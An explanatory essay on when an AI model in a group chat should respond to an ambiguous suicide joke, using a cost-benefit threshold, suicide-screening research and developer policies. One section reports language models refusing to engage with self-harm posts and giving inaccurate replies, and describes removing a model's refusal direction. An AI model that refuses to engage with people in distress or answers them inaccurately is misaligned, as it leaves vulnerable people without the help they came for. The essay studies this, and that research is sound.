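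But many of those friends were struggling themselves. One told a suicidal 18-year-old that they probably couldn't offer much comfort because they were depressed too. Another tried to stop a friend from self-harming by threatening to do the same. Several of the adults Brien and colleagues interviewed felt helpless or feared making things worse. Missing Ben's disclosure can therefore leave Ana to deal with it alone, without any advice on what to say.

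Friends are also much better at responding to a clear message than to a hint. Eleven of the 13 people in Brien and colleagues' study had intervened, and most of the disclosures they had seen were explicit. Some had stepped in "just in case" even when they doubted the person. Only one participant described an ambiguous disclosure, from a former colleague and friend who said she was going away and that it would help her. The participant understood what the friend meant only after she had died. One case can't show how often hints go unnoticed, but an assistant could add the most with messages like this, which it is also most likely to misread.

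Brien and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people browsed a simulated Facebook feed that included posts suggesting suicide risk. Only 20 to 30 percent responded positively, and most didn't interact with the posts at all. People may make less effort for a simulated feed than for a real friend, and most of Brien and colleagues' own participants did act when the disclosure was real. But some of them held back because other people were already commenting, which could easily happen in a group of four.

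A missed disclosure is also likely to do more harm at night. At 4 pm, Ana has already replied to Ben, and the others will probably see his message soon. Even if it were serious, the assistant might only slightly raise the chance that somebody talks to him. At 1:40 am, his friends may be asleep. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 am, when it is hardest to reach other people. A miss at that hour would still do very little harm if Dev was awake and had already phoned Ben, but the assistant would have no way of knowing that.

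## Deciding when to respond, and how visibly

Both errors do harm, so the assistant has to weigh them against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a real disclosure, *B* the net benefit of responding to a real one, and *C* the harm of responding to a joke. *B* is how much better off Ben would be if the assistant responded than if it said nothing, after subtracting harms such as exposing him in front of his friends.

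On average, responding gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so the assistant should respond if

pB > (1 − p)C

The right-hand side is C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

This fraction is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so any unit works as long as both use the same one.

### Each action has its own threshold

Suppose posting a helpline message to the whole group has *B* = 100 and *C* = 10. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 9 percent. A light private check-in with Ben, such as "rough day, how are you doing?", might do less good because it doesn't prompt his friends to help, so let *B* = 60. But if he was joking, he loses only a few seconds, so let *C* = 0.5. The threshold for the check-in is then 0.5/60.5, or about 0.8 percent. All four values are invented.

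Ana calculated that the chance Ben was suicidal was about 0.5 percent given the afternoon message and 5 percent given the night message, or 35 percent if she knew he had been having a terrible month. The table shows each action's average gain over staying silent.

| | Afternoon (0.5%) | Night (5%) | Night, after a terrible month (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public helpline message | −9.5 | −4.5 | +28.5 |
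| Light private check-in | −0.2 | +2.5 | +20.7 |

With these numbers, the assistant should ignore the afternoon message and respond to the night message by writing to Ben privately. It should post a helpline number only if it has other reasons to worry about him. A single threshold for all responses can't produce this pattern. With a 9 percent threshold, the assistant would ignore both messages. With a 0.8 percent threshold, it might post a public crisis message at night, even though there is a 95 percent chance that Ben isn't suicidal.

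A response can also be better than silence without being the best option. At 15 percent, both responses are better than silence, but the private check-in gains 8.6 and the public message gains 6.5. The public message is the better choice only above about 19 percent.

Even that depends on the message's benefit, *B*, being as high as 100. People rarely seem to call a helpline because a chatbot suggested it, so most of the benefit would have to come from Ana, Chi and Dev reading the message and acting on it. If *B* were 30, the threshold would rise to 25 percent, and the private check-in would be better at every probability.

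### What the assistant could do

| Action | What it reveals, and to whom | Do products allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent and keep watching | Nothing to the friends, though the assistant's operator still processes their messages | Yes, if the assistant reads the whole chat |
| Ask lightly in the group | Everyone sees that the assistant has noticed Ben's mood | Yes, if it can speak without a tag |
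| Write privately | Only Ben and the operator see the concern | Discord bots can message members who accept direct messages; Meta AI answers in the group |
| Give resources | Whoever reads the reply sees that the assistant suspects a crisis | Yes, and ChatGPT's training calls for it when someone expresses suicidal intent |
| Alert someone | The person alerted learns that self-harm came up | ChatGPT can alert a contact whom an adult has chosen, or a teenager's linked parent |

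Silence can be useful if the assistant is waiting for something specific. In the afternoon, it could wait for Ben to mention his next test date, which he might do soon. At night, it could wait for another message from him or a reply from a friend, but it needs a time limit because neither may arrive.

A light question in the group should make sense whether or not Ben is joking. "Ugh, again? How are you holding up?" is an ordinary response to a failed driving test, so if he is fine, it is less awkward than a crisis message. But if he is not fine, he would have to say so in front of three friends.

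Ben could answer more freely in private, although he might be unnerved to learn that an assistant had been reading his jokes for signs of risk. The assistant would also have to keep his answer private, even if Ana later asked the group whether he was all right. Chen and colleagues list exposing stored data to other users as one of the risks when an assistant built for one person serves several.

Resources have to suit the person. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the 988 crisis line, people in the UK to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an online directory. In a group chat, the assistant may not know which country Ben is in, and a number that works for Dev might not work for him.

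Alerting someone outside the chat reveals Ben's distress to a person who may not have known about it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a feature that lets users choose this person in advance. An adult can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software then detects what looks like a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

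As with alerts to parents, trained reviewers check each case before OpenAI sends anything. The notification says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asks the contact to check in, without quoting the chat.

Ben could nominate Ana so that only one friend would know instead of three. But he would have to do this before he needs it, and the announcement doesn't mention group chats. The reviewers would also have to make the hardest judgment, whether "lol kms fr this time" was a serious safety concern.

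### Asking about suicide directly

A private check-in can be vague, like "you ok?", or it can ask Ben directly whether he is having thoughts of suicide. There is good evidence that asking directly, at least in private, doesn't put the idea into someone's head, though people often worry that it will.

In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half the students took a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half took one without them. In a second survey two days later, 4.7 percent of the students who had been asked about suicide reported having suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before were no worse off for having been asked.

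Reviews of other studies have found similar results. In 2014 Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and found none in which asking about suicide led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation. DeCou and Schumann also found no significant harm when they combined 13 studies in 2018. The same year, Blades and colleagues combined 18 studies and found that ideation fell slightly, by about 0.13 standard deviations, after people had been exposed to questions or other material about suicide. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because people who feel very bad at one interview often feel somewhat better at the next.

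Researchers and clinicians mostly put these questions privately to people who had agreed to take part. The studies can't show what happens when software asks Ben the same thing in front of Ana, Chi and Dev. They also measured suicidal thoughts and distress, not embarrassment among friends. They support asking directly in a private message, but give little support for asking in the group chat.

### Models that refuse or recite a helpline

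An assistant can decide to respond and still respond badly. In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight language models 3,247 social media posts from three collections about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model didn't engage with what the person had written, even if the reply included a helpline number or disclaimer.

Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10 to 19 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 3 to 7 percent. The other five models rarely refused, but their replies still had faults. Goel and colleagues checked each reply for 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving wrong information or sounding too certain. On posts from r/SuicideWatch, between 18 and 64 percent of replies had at least one, depending on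 the model.

The researchers then tried telling the models what kind of post they were reading. For the r/SuicideWatch posts, they listed themes that a classifier had found, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. Refusals fell, but the replies didn't improve, and in four of the eight models faults became significantly more common. GPT-4o-mini's share of faulty replies rose from 39 to 57 percent, and Llama's from 56 to 72 percent.

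When Google's Gemma 3 27B was told that posts from X were about self-harm, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14 to 63 percent. The inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate. Connecting a detector to a chatbot could cause similar errors, because the detector also flags a message as a possible disclosure without indicating how to answer it.

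Instructions on how to respond worked much better. Clinicians on the team helped write a protocol with three levels of concern. The highest puts immediate safety and crisis resources first, the middle adds a direct question about safety, and the lowest calls for empathy without unnecessary crisis language. When the models received both the protocol and the information about the post, only 2 to 7 percent of their replies had faults. The protocol alone produced most of that improvement.

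Goel and colleagues also investigated why models refuse. They averaged a model's internal activity over ordinary harmful requests, none of them about suicide, and subtracted its average activity over harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activity linked to refusal. In Phi-4-mini and Llama, a post that produced more activity in this direction was more likely to get a refusal. When the researchers removed the direction, explicit refusals nearly disappeared, but faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons.

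The improvement from the protocol may be somewhat overstated. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged the replies. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so replies may score well just for following the protocol. The researchers also left out posts shorter than 20 characters, which would exclude a bare "kms", and tested no group conversations. It isn't clear that a model following the protocol would recognize Ben's afternoon message as needing only the lowest level.

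### Always respond, wait for clear signals, or leave it to friends

Someone who has lost a friend to suicide might want the assistant to respond to every "kms". Nobody can reliably tell from the text who is serious, asking seems to do no harm, and a short private message is a small interruption. And if every "kms" gets the same reply, the reply implies nothing about Ben in particular, so it can't embarrass him much.

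But a reply that implies nothing about Ben also gives his friends no reason to worry when he means it. They would soon stop reading such replies, and Ben would stop reading the private ones too. The argument is stronger in a group where people rarely write "kms".

Others think the assistant should respond only to clear signals. Friends could then joke without software judging them, and a person who hinted at distress could still take the hint back. Developers could also test the rule. Chatbots still miss some plain statements, so fixing that first is reasonable. But friends tend to notice plain statements anyway, and an assistant that waited for them would ignore Ben's night message.

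The remaining policy is to leave the matter to friends unless nobody answers. Friends know more than the assistant, and Ben would probably rather hear from them. This policy makes more sense when a friend is likely to step in. Suppose that in the afternoon there is a 90 percent chance that a friend will talk to Ben properly, and that the assistant's check-in adds nothing if one does. *B* then falls from 60 to 6, and the threshold for the check-in rises from 0.8 to 7.7 percent. If the chance at 1:40 am is only 20 percent, *B* is 48 and the threshold is 1 percent.

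*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting assistant that already works in a similar way. It joins a spoken discussion of a document and corrects factual mistakes, but only after giving people a few turns to correct themselves. In tests on artificial discussions, it stayed silent in 97 percent of the cases where the group fixed the problem. It responded to 91 percent of the gaps in the group's information and 77 percent of the wrong statements that nobody corrected. In a live trial with 23 people, participants preferred it to raise a hand before speaking.

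Ben's group is a harder case. A factual mistake is fixed once somebody states the right fact, and software can check that against the document. Ana's "LMAO" answers Ben but doesn't settle whether he is safe. If the assistant stayed silent after any reply, one laughing emoji would be enough to stop it from responding. At 1:40 am there may be no further turns to count, so it would have to count minutes instead. A raised hand in a group chat would also tell everyone that the assistant had noticed something.

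Leaving it to friends is still the best of the three policies, provided the assistant waits less time at night and looks for a reply that takes Ben seriously.

### Objections to the formula

Many people will object to any formula that weighs a possible death against embarrassment. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped by equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because their small losses don't add up to something worse than his pain. By the same reasoning, awkward moments might not outweigh a life, however many there are.

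That is a good reason not to calculate *C* by simply adding up minor annoyances. But the man at the television station is certainly suffering and rescuing him will certainly help, while the assistant doesn't know whether Ben is suffering or whether a message would help him. *B* is the value of somewhat improving Ben's chance of getting help, not the value of his life. If *B* were infinite, the threshold would be zero and the assistant would have to send a crisis message even after "good morning". Designers who refuse to choose numbers still make this comparison. If their assistant stays silent at 5 percent, they have decided that 19 mistaken messages do more harm than one correct message does good.

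A more practical problem is that *p* may be wrong. A detector is well calibrated if about 5 percent of the messages it scores at 5 percent are real disclosures. One built on private chats with an assistant could score "kms" among friends at 9 percent instead of 0.5, enough to reach the threshold for a public helpline message. Smaller errors matter too. If Ana's starting estimate for Ben were 2 in 1,000 instead of 1, the afternoon message would score 1 percent, just above the threshold for a private check-in.

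That second error would do little harm. Close to a threshold, responding and staying silent are worth nearly the same, and at 1 percent the private check-in gains only 0.1. The estimates for the night message ranged from 2 to 35 percent. The private check-in is worthwhile across that whole range, but the public message is worthwhile in only part of it. So when *p* is uncertain, the assistant has more reason to choose a response that would do little harm if the message wasn't a real crisis signal, and less reason to trust a calculation that favors a public one.

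The formula also treats each message in isolation, but every false positive makes later responses less useful. Suppose the group makes two real disclosures a year, and each mistaken check-in makes the assistant's responses to them 1 percent less useful. The loss is 1 percent of 2 × 60, or 1.2, which raises *C* from 0.5 to 1.7 and the threshold from 0.8 to 2.8 percent. If a mistaken public message makes later ones 5 percent less useful, its *C* doubles to 20 and its threshold rises from 9 to 17 percent. This is a serious objection to the original numbers, but the formula can account for it. The night message, at 5 percent, is still above the threshold for a private check-in.

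False alarms will also affect some people more than others. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of dark jokes, and Chi makes 100 a year while Dev makes 20, Chi gets five false alarms and Dev gets one. Each may also hurt Chi more. If the harm of a public false alarm is 30 for her instead of 10, her threshold should be 23 percent instead of 9. But a higher threshold would also make the assistant slower to respond when she is serious, and her depression may make a real crisis more likely. A private message is a better solution, since it does her little harm if the assistant is wrong.

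Detectors may also make more errors on some people's language than on others'. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained to recognize offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people. They didn't study self-harm, but a crisis detector that misreads a dialect could make similar errors. No choice of *B* and *C* fixes this, so a developer would have to measure the errors separately for different groups of users.

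### What developers' rules say

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should respond supportively when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide (OpenAI, 2025). This covers indirect remarks, such as a person saying everyone would be better off without them, and ambiguous statements that come with worrying details. In one example, a person who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary object that could be used for self-harm. The model should express concern instead of naming a shop.

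The rule has OpenAI's highest level of authority, so a developer who builds a bot on one of its models isn't supposed to be able to switch the rule off. But it is hard to apply to Ben. His afternoon message is ambiguous, and its only worrying detail is a failed driving test. "Fr this time" at 1:40 am might count as a worrying detail, but a 5 percent chance of risk hardly fits the words "strongly suggests". The rule doesn't mention jokes or include a lighter response for weaker signals.

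Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI gave guidance on when a model should interrupt people, unasked, to warn them of physical danger it sees on video. The model should say nothing if someone walks away from a pan on a lit stove, but speak if black smoke then rises from the pan. In unclear cases it should wait for "sufficient signal". Waiting works for a pan because a fire usually gives a visible warning, but Ben may never send a clearer message than the one he sent at night.

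Ben is learning to drive, so he could be 17, and OpenAI has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help;
- treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults;
- be open about what they can expect.

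If the risk is imminent, the model should urge a teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. For other credible risks, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the model should intervene early and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. It should also refuse to help them conceal harm.

These principles would favor responding to Ben sooner if he is 17, but they include no threshold for how likely a risk must be before it is credible. They can also conflict. Posting a helpline number under a joke about a driving test might put safety first but strike a 17-year-old as condescending.

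The model also needs Ben's age. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places people in the teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. At 17, he couldn't use Trusted Contact, though an alert could go to a linked parent.

Anthropic's rules are more general. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. It also says Claude should adapt to signs that a user is a minor without guessing their age from weak evidence. The emergency rule is firm, but it leaves open whether a message like Ben's counts as an emergency.

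Developers have published much less about groups. OpenAI wrote its self-harm rule for a single user, and it doesn't cover what to do when other people can read the reply. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had extended its teen protections to group chats, but it didn't say whether the model should raise a safety concern in front of a teenager's friends. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update to the Model Spec mentions neither group chats nor ambiguous signs of self-harm.

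OpenAI is retiring ChatGPT's group chats, so it has less reason to write such a rule. Someone who adds a bot to a Discord server will have to decide for themselves whether only Ben should see its reply.
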